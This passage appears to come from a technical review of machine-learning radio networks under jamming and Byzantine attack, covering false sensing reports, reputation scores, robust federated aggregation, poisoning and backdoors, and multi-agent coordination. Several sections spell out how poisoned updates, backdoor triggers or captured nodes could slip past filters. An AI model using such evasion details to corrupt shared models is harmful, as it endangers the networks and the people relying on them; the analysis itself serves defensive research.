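Exploration matters most when conditions improve. A radio can detect immediately that a jammer has come closer, because its transmissions start to fail. But if the jammer moves away, a radio transmitting at low power detects no change, because its transmissions were already getting through, so it has to try a higher power to discover that it can use one. In Sagduyu and colleagues' simulation, a radio that has reduced its random choices to 1% randomly tries any particular power level only about once in 10,000 slots. Exploring more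 would find the improvement sooner, but most of the extra trials would use too much power if the jammer were still nearby.

Choosing the experiments more carefully can reduce this burden. Abdolkhani and colleagues use a version of UCB that accounts for how much jamming each action has met as well as its reward. A tactical radio could also test power levels just above its current one instead of trying all 101 at random.

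A deep Q-network has a further problem because it trains on stored experience. The one Sagduyu and colleagues use keeps the last 100,000 slots, or 500 episodes. Fifty episodes after the jammer moves, only a tenth of the stored experience comes from the new position. A store one-tenth the size would contain only new experience by then, and would also get rid of poisoned data ten times sooner. But it would have lost all record of the jammer's old position, and training on the new data could overwrite what the network had learned about it, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Some of the same researchers published a 2024 paper on preventing this in anti-jamming controllers.

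The simulation is well suited to testing forgetting, because the jammer alternates between two positions. A radio that retained what it learned at the first position should recover faster when the jammer returned there, but Sagduyu and colleagues do not compare the two recovery times. Saving a copy of the controller for each position would avoid relearning, much as the switched policies in the previous section do, and later poisoned data could not alter the saved copies. The radio would still have to determine which copy to load, and a copy saved during an attack might already reflect that attack.

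## False sensing reports and model updates from compromised radios

An adversary can mislead a radio that learns alone only through that radio's antenna or software, but when radios pool what they sense or learn, an adversary that captures one of them can mislead the others too. The captured radio, called a Byzantine radio, can send false sensing reports about which channels are occupied, or corrupt the model updates that radios share in federated learning.

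### False reports about which channels are in use

A radio behind a hill may miss a signal that its neighbours receive clearly. In cooperative sensing, each radio therefore sends a fusion centre either its decision on whether a channel is occupied or its raw power reading. The centre combines these reports into one decision. Sending false reports to the centre is called spectrum sensing data falsification.

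The survey *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes two aims an adversary may have in sending false sensing reports. One is to make the network interfere with a channel's rightful user by reporting the busy channel as idle. The other is to keep other radios off an idle channel by reporting it as busy, so that the adversary can use it alone. On a battlefield, the same reports could send a unit's radios onto a jammed channel or make them abandon a clear one.

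The number of false reports an adversary needs depends on how the centre combines the radios' reports. If the centre declares a channel busy whenever any radio reports it busy, one Byzantine radio can make every channel look busy. If it requires all the radios to report a channel busy, one Byzantine radio can make every channel look idle.

A majority vote is harder to corrupt, but it loses much of its value well before the Byzantine radios become a majority. Suppose nine radios each judge a channel correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right 99.9% of the time. If three of them always reverse their verdicts, the vote is right 91.3% of the time, barely better than one honest radio. If four do, it is right only 70.7% of the time, and each honest radio would do better to rely on its own verdict.

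*Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) describes such attacks with three quantities. A share α of the radios is Byzantine, and these radios change "busy" to "idle" with probability P₀₁ and "idle" to "busy" with probability P₁₀. Suppose every radio detects a busy channel with probability P_d and wrongly senses an idle one as busy with probability P_f. The chance that a randomly chosen report says "busy" is then higher for a busy channel than for an idle one by

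(P_d − P_f) · [1 − α(P₀₁ + P₁₀)]

When this difference is zero, the report gives no information about the channel. If the Byzantine radios reverse every verdict, the difference is zero at α = 1/2, which Zhang and colleagues call the blind point. If they only change "idle" to "busy", it is zero only when all the radios are Byzantine.

Byzantine radios can blind the centre with a smaller share of the network if they sense better than honest radios, which they might do by pooling their readings before reporting. If P_d − P_f is 0.6 for honest radios and 0.9 for Byzantine ones, the blind point falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40% of the network.

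### Reputation weights and radios that behave well at first

The standard defence gives more weight to radios with a good record. In *Preserving the Location Privacy of Secondary Users in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2018), the centre declares a channel busy if

Σ wᵢbᵢ ≥ λ

where bᵢ is 1 if radio i reports "busy" and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its weight, and λ is the voting threshold. The weights come from a beta reputation, which counts how often each radio was right and wrong. In its usual form, a radio with m correct reports and d wrong ones scores

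(m + 1) / (m + d + 2)

A new radio scores 0.5, and one that was right 90 times in 100 scores 0.89.

The weakness is that a captured radio keeps the reputation it earned before capture. After 1,000 correct reports, a radio's score is 0.999. If an adversary then captures it and makes every report false, the score takes another 1,000 reports to fall back to 0.5. Until then, the centre scores the captured radio higher than a new honest one.

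Discounting old reports shortens this period. *Comprehensive Reputation-Based Security Mechanism against Dynamic SSDF Attack in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2016) uses only the most recent sensing periods and gives the latest ones the most weight. A radio gains 1 point when its report matches the network's decision and loses τ points when it does not. The method is meant for radios that switch between true and false reports, such as the paper's example of a radio that an enemy controls for a while before withdrawing from the battlefield.

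The penalty τ is difficult to set. With τ = 2, a radio that is wrong a third of the time gains as many points as it loses, so an adversary can falsify many reports without driving this part of the score below zero. With τ = 9, the break-even error rate falls to 10%, but an honest radio in a poor position may be wrong more often than that. The full scheme also includes separate reward and punishment factors, but a short memory still lets a captured radio recover its standing by behaving well for a while.

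Feng et al. describe attackers that lie about only a few chosen users of the spectrum (*Securing Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*). A radio that reports on 20 channels and falsifies one still looks 95% reliable. Scoring each channel separately would expose the pattern, but each score would be based on a twentieth of the evidence.

The scores also depend on the network's decision being right. If Byzantine radios sway that decision, honest radios lose weight for disagreeing with it. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) cites a result that no reputation system improves the decision once the share of radios that are attackers passes a certain level. Zhang and colleagues describe schemes that check reports against those from a few radios known to be reliable, or against whether later transmissions on the channel succeeded. A jammer could undermine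 the second check by waiting for an honest "idle" report and then jamming the channel.

Poor reception can produce the same error rate as an attack. A well-placed but compromised radio that senses correctly 90% of the time and reverses a quarter of its reports is wrong 30% of the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). An honest radio behind a hill could be wrong just as often. *Multinomial Trust in Presence of Uncertainty and Adversaries in DSA networks*, by Bhattacharjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, includes this kind of monitoring uncertainty in its trust scores. Other schemes compare each radio only with those nearby, since they should receive similar signals. This requires the radios to disclose their positions, which a military unit may not want to transmit.

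### Combining model updates

Sensing data can reveal a device's past locations even when its reports do not state them. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) gives this as a reason to train a sensing model by federated learning, which keeps the data on the devices. But the server then receives model updates of thousands of numbers instead of a "busy" or "idle" report, and it cannot inspect the data behind them.

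Suppose five radios each send an update for the same model weight: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20. The four honest updates average 1.0, but the plain mean of all five is −3.2, so one Byzantine radio has moved the weight in the wrong direction.

Discarding values far from the mean would not help here. The false update also inflates the standard deviation, to 8.4, so −20 lies only two standard deviations from the mean. Among five values, none can ever lie further out than that, however extreme it is. Designers therefore use rules that one extreme value cannot distort:

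| Rule | How it combines n updates | Result here | Assumption about Byzantine radios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value of each weight | 1.0 | Fewer than half of the radios |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drops the z highest and z lowest values and averages the rest | About 0.97 | At most z radios, with n greater than 2z |
| Krum | Selects the one complete update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 | At most f radios, with n at least 2f + 3 |

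With z = 1, the trimmed mean drops −20 and 1.1 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest updates and selects the update with the lowest score. With five updates and f = 1, it uses the two nearest. Each update of 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 and −20 scores about 878.

The median and the trimmed mean combine each weight separately, so they may produce a model that no radio trained. Krum keeps one radio's update intact but discards what all the others learned in that round. Krum and the trimmed mean also need an upper limit on the number of Byzantine radios, which a unit in the field would have to guess.

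### Honest radios that send different updates

All three rules work best when honest updates are similar, but radios in different places train on different data. A radio in a town receives reflections, local interference and signals from neighbouring radios that a radio in open country does not, so its training may move the same weight in the opposite direction.

Suppose three radios in open terrain send updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two in a town send −2.0 and −2.1. The median is 0.9, so the shared model does not reflect what the town radios learned. If a Byzantine radio joins and sends −2.05, the median becomes −0.55. No outlier test would catch this false update, because it falls between two honest ones. It still does more damage than the −20 in the earlier example, which left the median at 1.0.

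*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) measured how differences between devices' data affect defences against compromised devices. Its models identify the modulation of a received signal and do not control a network. Ten devices trained together, and from round 25 three of them trained on signals altered by projected gradient descent. The paper compared its own defence with two other ways of combining the devices' updates, the median and the trimmed mean. Against the strongest attack, both were at least 9 percentage points less accurate than the paper's defence when every device had similar data, and over 13 points less accurate when each device had only five of the ten signal types. Against the weakest attack on dissimilar data, both did slightly worse than plain averaging, probably because they rejected useful updates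 from honest devices.

The median and the trimmed mean also rejected 34% to 38% of honest contributions, whether or not the devices had similar data. Much of this loss must therefore come from the rules themselves, because they discard values even when all are honest.

The researchers' own defence has the server test each device's model on 500 labelled signals. The server rejects a model whose accuracy is 30 to 40 percentage points below that of the previous shared model, and sets the exact margin from the differences among the devices' outputs. Accuracy stayed within 4 points of the level without an attack, even with dissimilar data. This result is hard to carry over to a controller, because there is no list of correct channel choices to test it against. A server could run each controller in a simulator, but a backdoored controller would probably pass unless the simulation included its trigger.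 A 30-point margin also leaves room for a less damaging attack that continues for many rounds.

Robust aggregation depends on honest radios outnumbering Byzantine ones. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* states that existing defences often fail when a large share of the participating devices are malicious.

### A central server or exchange between neighbours

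A central server can compare updates from the whole network, which makes an unusual one easier to spot. However, if a false update gets past the server's checks, it reaches every radio in the next round. An enemy that captures the server can send any model to every radio, and an enemy that jams the server's links stops the shared training.

In peer-to-peer exchange, each radio combines its own model with those of its neighbours, so there is no central server for the enemy to capture. Errors spread one hop at a time. If each radio averages five models, a single false update enters its neighbours' models at a fifth of its strength. But a compromised radio can send a new false update every round, and a different one to each neighbour. In *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*, Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019) studied poisoning in networks without a central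 server, intended for coalition military operations.

In a consensus algorithm for shared sensing, radios repeatedly average their readings with their neighbours' until they all hold the same value. In a network of m radios, adding a to one radio's value at any step raises the final average by a/m, so a compromised radio can shift the result further by repeating the addition. In one example from *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, two of 20 sensors each add 27 to their measurements. This raises the average by 2.7, and the network detects a signal when there is none.

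If each radio accepts deviations of up to λ, an attacker can also add almost λ at every step, and the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues describe a defence that reduces the tolerance as the honest radios' values converge. If the spread of those values halves at every step, so does the tolerance, and the attacker can add at most λ + λ/2 + λ/4 + …, or 2λ in total.

Under the conditions in the table, a radio with f Byzantine neighbours needs at least 2f + 1 updates, including its own, to use the median or trimmed mean, so at least f of its neighbours must be honest. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 updates, so at least f + 2 neighbours must be honest. If a radio has four neighbours and one is Byzantine, the median still works after jamming cuts off two of the honest ones, but Krum's condition fails if jamming cuts off even one.

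Jamming and false updates are therefore more dangerous together. If a jammer cuts off all three honest neighbours, the radio is left with its own update of 1.0 and a false one of −20, and the median of two numbers is their average, −9.5. With a central server and 20 radios, four of them Byzantine, a jammer would have to block 12 honest radios to leave equal numbers of honest and Byzantine ones. A radio or server can prevent this kind of corruption by skipping a round when too few updates arrive, although the jammer can then still delay learning.

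A network may still fail to learn a common model even if its radios have enough honest neighbours. If a single link joins two groups of radios that have learned different models, the radios at either end may reject each other's updates as outliers, and the groups will never converge.

Intermittent links also make honest radios look suspicious, because a radio that has been out of contact sends an update based on an old model. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their defence that gives newly arrived devices a more lenient threshold. The lenient threshold improved accuracy by at least 3 percentage points when new devices replaced some of the existing ones every ten rounds and data differed between devices. A captured radio could exploit this leniency by repeatedly leaving and rejoining.

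### Poisoned training without a server

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates serverless training among 100 vehicles, 94 of which have data. Each vehicle trains a small neural network to classify safety messages from other vehicles as benign or as part of a flooding attack. It then sends its weights to its neighbours, averages the weights it receives into its own model, and repeats this for 201 rounds as the connections change. The model does not choose channels, power levels or routes. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

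In one attack, the adversary relabels malicious training messages as benign. A vehicle training alone missed 23% of malicious messages when the labels were clean, 54% when half of the malicious labels were flipped, and 100% when all of them were flipped. Demir and colleagues then attacked the 25, 47 or 70 vehicles with the most connections. They conclude that sharing makes the network more resilient because the adversary has to attack many vehicles to do as much damage.

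However, an attack on an isolated vehicle harms only that vehicle, while sharing spreads the harm to others. The table compares the measured rate of missed attacks with an estimate for 94 vehicles that train alone, which assumes that each would perform like the one tested.

| Vehicles attacked | Malicious labels flipped | Missed with sharing | Estimated average if all train alone |
|---|---|---|---|
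| 25 | Half | 46% | 31% |
| 25 | All | 55% | 44% |
| 47 | Half | 55% | 39% |
| 47 | All | 67% | 62% |
| 70 | Half | 68% | 46% |
| 70 | All | 85% | 80% |

On this estimate, sharing made the average result worse in every case. It keeps an attacked vehicle from going completely blind but worsens results for the vehicles that the adversary did not attack. Demir and colleagues do not report how the shared model performs without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the difference the attack caused.

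The sharing figures of 67% and 68% above correct an apparent error in the paper. In those rows, the probabilities of labelling a malicious message benign or malicious add up to 1 only if two columns are swapped. The paper reports that attacking the best-connected vehicles does more damage than two other ways of choosing targets. After the correction, however, the three methods average between 62% and 64%, and attacking the vehicles in the largest connected groups does slightly more damage than the other two.

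The other attack plants a backdoor. The adversary changes the position in some malicious training messages to a chosen point on the map and labels the messages benign, so the model learns to accept malicious messages that give this position. When a vehicle trained alone, altering 3% of the data made the model accept 83% of malicious messages with the chosen position, while its performance on ordinary messages changed little. With sharing, an attack on 10 vehicles made the models accept such messages slightly more than 20% of the time on average. If those 10 vehicles had trained alone on data with 10% altered, the average across the network would be 11%, by a similar estimate.

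Demir and colleagues defend against poisoning by removing suspicious training data. To counter flipped labels, they group each vehicle's messages into two clusters and discard any message labelled benign that lies closer to the centre of the malicious cluster. A version that knew the original labels caught 78% of the poisoned messages and wrongly flagged 27% of the good ones. Their test set had 1,582 messages, 443 of them poisoned, so this version would discard about 346 poisoned messages and 308 good ones if the 27% applies to all the unpoisoned messages.

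For the backdoor, a filter measures how far each position is from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). In the five-update example, that unit is 0.1, so −20 is 210 units from the median, although it was only two standard deviations from the mean. The filter improved detection of malicious messages by an average of 38.8%. An adversary could probably evade it by choosing a trigger position near the middle of the area, where ordinary positions are common.

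Both filters run on the vehicle whose data may be poisoned, so they help if an adversary has altered the data but not the vehicle's software. A Byzantine radio can skip the filter and send any weights. Demir and colleagues do not test false weights, and their vehicles average the weights they receive without a robust aggregation rule.

### EdgeAgentX

*EdgeAgentX* (Ray, 2025) comes closer to tactical network control. It simulates 20 mobile radios in a 5-by-5-kilometre area that relay messages through one another to a gateway. Each radio's learned controller chooses, among other things, the channel, power level and next hop. The controllers learn to coordinate through multi-agent reinforcement learning, and a server at a command post averages their models.

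The simulation compares EdgeAgentX with three other learned controllers. Packets took about 25 milliseconds to arrive with EdgeAgentX, 40 with radios that learned independently, 30 with federated learning but no explicit coordination, and 20 with a central controller that knew the state of the whole network. The simulation doesn't include a conventional routing protocol or a fixed frequency plan, so it doesn't show whether learning improves on what military radios already do.

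Ray describes an attack in which up to 20% of the radios send poisoned updates, but reports a result only for 10% (two radios), combined with intermittent jamming in one region. Performance fell by about 5% with all defences in place and by about 20% with none. Each experiment ran five times with different random seeds, but the paper does not report how much these results varied.

The undefended network averaged updates without any filter, so two Byzantine radios could have moved the shared model arbitrarily far. The network's loss of only 20%, part of which came from jamming, suggests that the poisoned updates were mild. The paper does not describe how the Byzantine radios generated them.

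The comparison also removes three defences at once: the filter for suspicious updates, training on jammed or altered inputs, and the authentication and encryption of messages. The 15-point gain could come mostly from training on jammed inputs, for example, with the filter adding little. Ray says that the server detects anomalies and excludes or down-weights suspicious updates, but does not give the rule or compare it with the median, trimmed mean or Krum. A more informative test would remove one defence at a time, with jamming and poisoning tested separately.

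EdgeAgentX is distributed only in how the radios choose their actions, although Ray describes it as fully distributed. Training depends on the server, and each radio's critic uses the states and actions of all the radios. The simulation does not include an enemy that captures the server, cuts its links, or falsifies the states and actions that the critics use.

### Checking the software that produced an update

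A network can check whether the radio that sent an update was running approved software, instead of judging the update by its contents. In remote attestation, a protected part of the radio's hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the running program and signs it together with a new random number from the checker. The checker compares the fingerprint with the approved program's. The random number prevents a captured radio from replaying an old answer.

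A Virginia Tech project on federated learning in military networks aims to extend this to the training program and the data it uses. Such a check could show that a vehicle in Demir and colleagues' network had run its filter. The project also plans to develop robust aggregation and a way for nearby radios to make decisions together when they lose contact with the server, on the assumption that they observe similar conditions. It has not yet reported results.

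Intermittent links complicate attestation. If a radio can't answer a challenge in real time, it must store evidence for a later check, and the network needs a limit on how old that evidence may be. A strict limit excludes uncompromised radios that have been out of contact, while a loose one accepts radios that the enemy captured after their last check. The protected hardware must also withstand tampering by an enemy that has captured the radio and has time to work on it.

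Attestation doesn't protect against false signals at the antenna, because an update computed correctly from bad data still passes. Several honest radios near the same false transmitter could all send similar wrong updates, and if those updates are the majority, taking the median might not filter them out.

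## Training many radios to coordinate under jamming

Radios that pool their sensing reports still have to divide the channels among themselves. If ten radios each learn the same response to a jammer, they may all move to the same clear channel and interfere with one another. Researchers therefore train the radios as a team, an approach called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### When every radio is learning at once

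Suppose two radios share channels A and B. Each earns 1 if it has a channel to itself and 0 if they collide. Both start with a value of 1 for A and 0.95 for B, and both use Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future rewards. Both pick A and collide, which lowers their value for A to 0.9, so both move to B and collide again. After 20 slots, each radio values both channels at about a third, although either channel would be worth 1 if the radios split up. A random choice by one of them would eventually break the pattern, but each radio's past rewards poorly predict what it will earn on a channel once the other radio changes its policy.

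The proofs that a single learner settles on a good policy assume a stable environment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains that this assumption fails when several agents learn at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls independent learning a surprisingly strong baseline, especially when the learners share weights and have similar roles. But *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training a separate network for each agent usually takes longer to reach a stable policy.

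A single central controller would avoid the problem by choosing for every radio, but it would have too many combinations to compare. Ten radios on four channels have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible channel assignments, even before counting power levels. The controller would also need a working link to every radio in every slot.

The usual compromise, found in many of the designs described at the start, is to train the radios centrally and then let each one act alone. The central program can use every radio's observations and actions, so it can account for how a change in one radio's policy affects another's environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) recommends this approach for cooperative control in O-RAN.

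### Splitting a team's value between two radios

The radios need individual values to act on, but the reward belongs to the team. Value decomposition gives each radio i its own Q-value, Qᵢ, and trains these values so that together they predict the team's reward. In the example above, the team earns:

| | Radio 2 on A | Radio 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Radio 1 on A | 0 | 2 |
| Radio 1 on B | 2 | 0 |

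The simplest method adds the two radios' Q-values. If all four channel combinations occur equally often in training, the team's average reward is 1 whichever channel either radio uses. The best-fitting sum is therefore 1 for every combination, and neither radio learns a higher Q-value for one channel than for the other.

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which also receives the global state s:

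Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Q_N; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

The condition means that raising one radio's Q-value can never lower the team's value, Q_tot. Each radio can therefore choose the action with its own highest Q-value, and the team will get the highest Q_tot without searching the million combinations.

In the example, QMIX could give radio 1 a Q-value of 1 for A and 0 for B, and radio 2 the reverse. The mixing network could then output 2 when both Q-values are 1 and 0.67 otherwise, which is the best fit the condition allows. Radio 1 then chooses A and radio 2 chooses B. The network still gives the opposite split a value of 0.67 instead of 2. QMIX guarantees only that the radios' local choices match the combination with the highest estimated value, and the mixing network's estimates may be wrong.

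### The ten-radio swarm

In December 2025, Abolhassani and colleagues used QMIX to train the swarm of transmitter–receiver pairs described at the start. Their jammer measures the total power it receives from all radios on one channel at a time. If the total reaches the jammer's threshold, it either stays on that channel and sets the threshold to 0.4 or hops to the next channel and sets it to 0.2. If the total is below the threshold, it either stays and sets the threshold to 0.2 or hops and sets it to 0.4.

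The jammer responds to total power, so one radio can expose another. Two radios whose signals each reach the jammer with a power of 0.15 would go undetected on separate channels, but on the same channel their combined power is 0.30, which can trigger it.

In the first test, signal strengths did not fade and only one radio could usefully transmit on each channel. The team lost 1 point for every pair of radios that interfered. Abolhassani and colleagues compared ten trained radios with an ideal team that always knows the jammer's channel and threshold. The ideal team runs one radio at full power on each clear channel, runs one just below the threshold on the jammer's channel, and keeps the rest silent.

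The trained radios came close to the ideal team with eight or ten channels, but with four they learned more slowly and the gap widened. The abstract's claim that the policies "nearly match" the ideal therefore fits the tests with eight or ten channels better than the test with four. After training, the radios used only local observations but kept their throughput and still avoided one another.

Most of the difficulty in this test probably came from sharing channels, since the jammer does little harm to a well-coordinated team. Suppose the noise is 0.1 and the maximum power is 1, as in the two-radio simulation described earlier, and the two thresholds are equally likely. With ten channels, the ideal team then averages 3.31 bits per second per hertz per radio, compared with 3.46 without a jammer. With four channels, it averages 1.23 with the jammer and 1.38 without. The jammer lowers the average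 by 0.15 in both cases, while having four channels instead of ten lowers it by about 2.1.

The second test added fading and let distant radios reuse a channel, with a smaller penalty for interference between radios that are farther apart. It compared QMIX with two rules that use local information. One is a version of UCB, and the other keeps its channel if the last slot went well and otherwise moves to the channel with the least interference. On four channels, QMIX beat both rules with five pairs of radios, and its advantage exceeded 50% with ten pairs.

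That margin does not show how much joint training contributed. Neither rule accounts for the jammer's threshold, and both reduce power as sensed interference rises, which also weakens the radio's own signal. Radios following the second rule may all move to the same quiet channel at once. QMIX's advantage could have come from better power control, memory or coordination. A comparison with ten independent deep Q-networks would help separate these effects, but Abolhassani and colleagues did not include one.

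They also report that more frequent updates from a central server help when channels are scarce. A tactical network would then depend most on the server when it had the least spare bandwidth for those updates. They leave jammers that learn, multiple jammers and noisy sensing for future work.

### Coordinating routes

In a network where messages travel over several hops, a jammed radio can also block traffic between other radios. Abuzainab, Erpek and colleagues (2019), in *QoS and Jamming-Aware Wireless Networking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 40 friendly nodes and ten hostile ones, three of which jammed. Under ordinary geographic routing, a node keeps sending packets through a jammed neighbour towards the destination. In one of their two alternatives, a node that senses a strong signal tells its neighbours it is jammed, and they stop routing through it. In the other, nodes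 use information from two hops away to route packets around the jammed area.

Jamming began after 5,000 of the 15,000 slots, and neither alternative, both of which are fixed rules, lost throughput on average over 30 runs. The system used learning to choose each node's role: transmit, receive, wait, jam an eavesdropper or jam the enemy's own traffic. Learned roles tripled throughput compared with fixed roles. However, the reward weighted throughput at 15, stopping eavesdroppers at 5 and jamming enemy traffic at 3, and the nodes became less successful at the last two tasks as they learned. Some of the extra throughput probably came from nodes that stopped doing those tasks.

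Kaviani, Ryu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCQ+*, trained a controller for one routing decision in mobile networks. Their work builds on an existing protocol, CQ+, in which each node stores two numbers for every neighbour and destination. One, h, estimates the number of hops on that route. The other, c, is the node's confidence in the route, from 0 to 1. The node chooses the neighbour with the lowest value of

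h × (1 − c)

A three-hop route with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.3, so it beats a two-hop route with a confidence of 0.6, which scores 0.8; the lower score wins. The node then sends the packet either to the best-scoring neighbour alone or to all its neighbours. In CQ+, the probability of a broadcast is roughly 1 − c, because broadcasting helps when c, the confidence in the route, is low. DeepCQ+ replaces the broadcast rule with a small neural network and leaves the choice of neighbour unchanged.

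All DeepCQ+ nodes use the same neural network. Its inputs describe only a node's four best neighbours, so their size doesn't grow with the network. Kaviani and colleagues trained it on 12-node networks carrying one flow of data, then tested it on networks with up to 30 nodes, faster movement, larger areas and up to four flows. DeepCQ+ delivered 1–5% more packets than CQ+ and needed 10–25% fewer transmissions per delivered packet. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work.

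These results are good evidence that one policy can work across different network sizes and movement patterns. They provide little evidence about how the policy would perform against an adversary, because the tests included neither a jammer nor a node that sent false information. Unlike a moving vehicle, which breaks links regardless of how the network responds, a jammer can target the busiest link and follow the traffic when the network reroutes it.

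Much of the same team was more cautious two years later. In *DeepADMR*, Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023) write that the performance of DeepCQ+ "is only verified within the trained and tested environments", so using it in a tactical network carries high risk. They added a detector that compares the rewards the controller predicts with those it receives, and raises an alarm when large errors accumulate. They report that the detector worked under channel disruptions, fast movement and larger networks than in training. The alarm can warn a unit that the policy has met unfamiliar conditions, but those conditions may not be the result of an attack.

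### Sharing spectrum without an attacker

Two papers from October 2026 test how well separate controllers can coordinate without an adversary. In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026) simulate radars that share 100 MHz without exchanging messages or model weights. Each radar chooses its own centre frequency and bandwidth. It sends a pulse in one of every 20 short time intervals and listens in the other 19, but its band counts as occupied throughout.

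They compared three learning methods with a simple sense-and-avoid rule, which takes the widest gap in the latest interval. The learning methods were a deep Q-network, an actor-critic method called PPO, and their own method, M-FOS, which also adjusts its learning settings during training. The table gives averages per radar, in MHz, for one set of recorded background signals.

| Method | Collisions, alone | Collisions, group of three | Bandwidth used, alone | Bandwidth used, group of three |
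|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-and-avoid | 0.2 | 40.7 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| PPO | 2.8 | 13.9 | 60.2 | 42.6 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.5 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| M-FOS | 0.4 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 10.2 |

Sense-and-avoid had the fewest collisions when a radar operated alone, but by far the most when radars operated in a group. A radar using this rule often senses that another radar's band is empty between pulses and moves into it. Elliott and colleagues write that a longer memory could partly fix this, but that the rule would still not adapt to other radars that are learning.

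The M-FOS radars avoided one another largely by using little spectrum. Their average bandwidth was close to the 10 MHz minimum, so three of them needed only about 30 of the 100 MHz. This test was much less crowded than the one with ten swarm radios on four channels. In a single run with one radar of each kind, the one that picked a band at random and never moved received more reward than the deep Q-network in two of three environments.

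Elliott and colleagues did not study jamming, and the background signals in these tests are recordings or simulations that do not respond to the radars. If radars learn that a brief pulse reserves a band, an adversary might keep them out of that band with a false radar that transmits 5% of the time.

In *Federated Agentic AI for Interference-Aware Adaptive Spectrum Coordination*, Baziza Paz, Cohen and Cohen (2026) test whether radios can learn to coordinate without sending their experience to a central program. In their system, FASCIA, several wireless networks share ten partly overlapping channels. A manager in each network chooses the network's channel based on users' reports of which channels are good enough. The managers train by federated learning with a central server, and a penalty discourages each manager's weights from moving far from the shared model between rounds. After training,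 the managers exchange no messages.

The researchers scored each result by averaging the mean share of satisfied users across the networks with the share in the worst-served network. With up to seven networks, the range used in training, FASCIA scored 0.98 and central training scored 0.99. With eight to 15 networks, the better version of FASCIA scored 0.85 and central training scored 0.86. Managers can therefore learn to share spectrum almost as well from pooled weights as from pooled experience. The networks take turns choosing channels in the simulation, which makes this easier because two of them never move to the same channel at once.

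Baziza Paz and colleagues give communication overhead as one reason not to collect experience centrally, but in their set-up sending weights takes more bandwidth than sending the experience would. By their formula, the model for ten channels has 36,234 weights, or about 145 kilobytes at four bytes each. The 20 new experiences a manager gathers each round would take about 2.4 kilobytes. On a link of 64 kilobits per second, uploading the weights would take 18 seconds per round, or five hours over the 1,000 training rounds. Keeping sensing data private may justify the extra traffic, but a tactical unit would do better to finish the training before a mission. The server also uses a plain average, which does not protect against a Byzantine manager.

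### How coordination breaks down

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that an adversary can defeat a team without making any member malfunction. They say a team has "coordination integrity" when its members hold consistent beliefs, exchange credible information, and keep stable commitments to one another. They warn that an adversary can time small errors to occur when the team is reassigning tasks. The paper contains no experiments.

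Two radios can collide even when both follow their rules correctly, if they differ in which channels they sense as clear. Suppose radio 1 takes the lowest-numbered clear channel and radio 2 takes the next clear one. All the channels are clear, but a false signal makes channel 1 look busy to radio 1 alone. Radio 1 therefore takes channel 2. Radio 2 still senses channel 1 as clear, so it also takes channel 2.

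Experiments support this kind of attack on cooperative learners in general. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, altered observations so that team members perceived their surroundings differently. They report that the attacks worked across 22 environments, even when the adversary had no access to the policies or observations. A radio adversary would still have to produce the altered observations through real antennas.

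Lost messages can also mislead a network. The swarm radios, the radars and FASCIA's managers exchange no coordination messages in operation, so a jammer has none to block. DeepCQ+ relies on acknowledgements. Kaviani, Ryu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Scalable Routing with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for MANETs*, a longer account of the protocol, give the update for a failed transmission or a missing acknowledgement as

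c ← (1 − λ)c

If λ is 0.2, three missing acknowledgements reduce a confidence of 0.9 to 0.46, even if every packet arrived. Under the CQ+ rule, the chance of a broadcast rises from about 10% to 54%. A jammer that blocked only acknowledgements could make the network flood itself with duplicate packets. This follows from the update rule, but the published tests do not measure it, and DeepCQ+'s neural network might respond differently. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) mentions training methods for networks that lose messages at a rate unknown in advance.

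The same protocol would let one captured or deceived radio mislead others. Each acknowledgement carries the neighbour's hop count and confidence, and the more confidence the neighbour claims, the more weight its hop count gets. At full confidence, the claimed hop count replaces the old estimate at once. Suppose a captured radio falsely claims to be one hop from the destination, and the sender's confidence in it starts at 0.5. After six such replies, its route scores 0.26 and displaces the genuine route, which scored 0.3. The sender then passes on the false figures in its own acknowledgements. Signing messages would not help against a captured radio. This weakness is also inferred from the published rules, not from a test.

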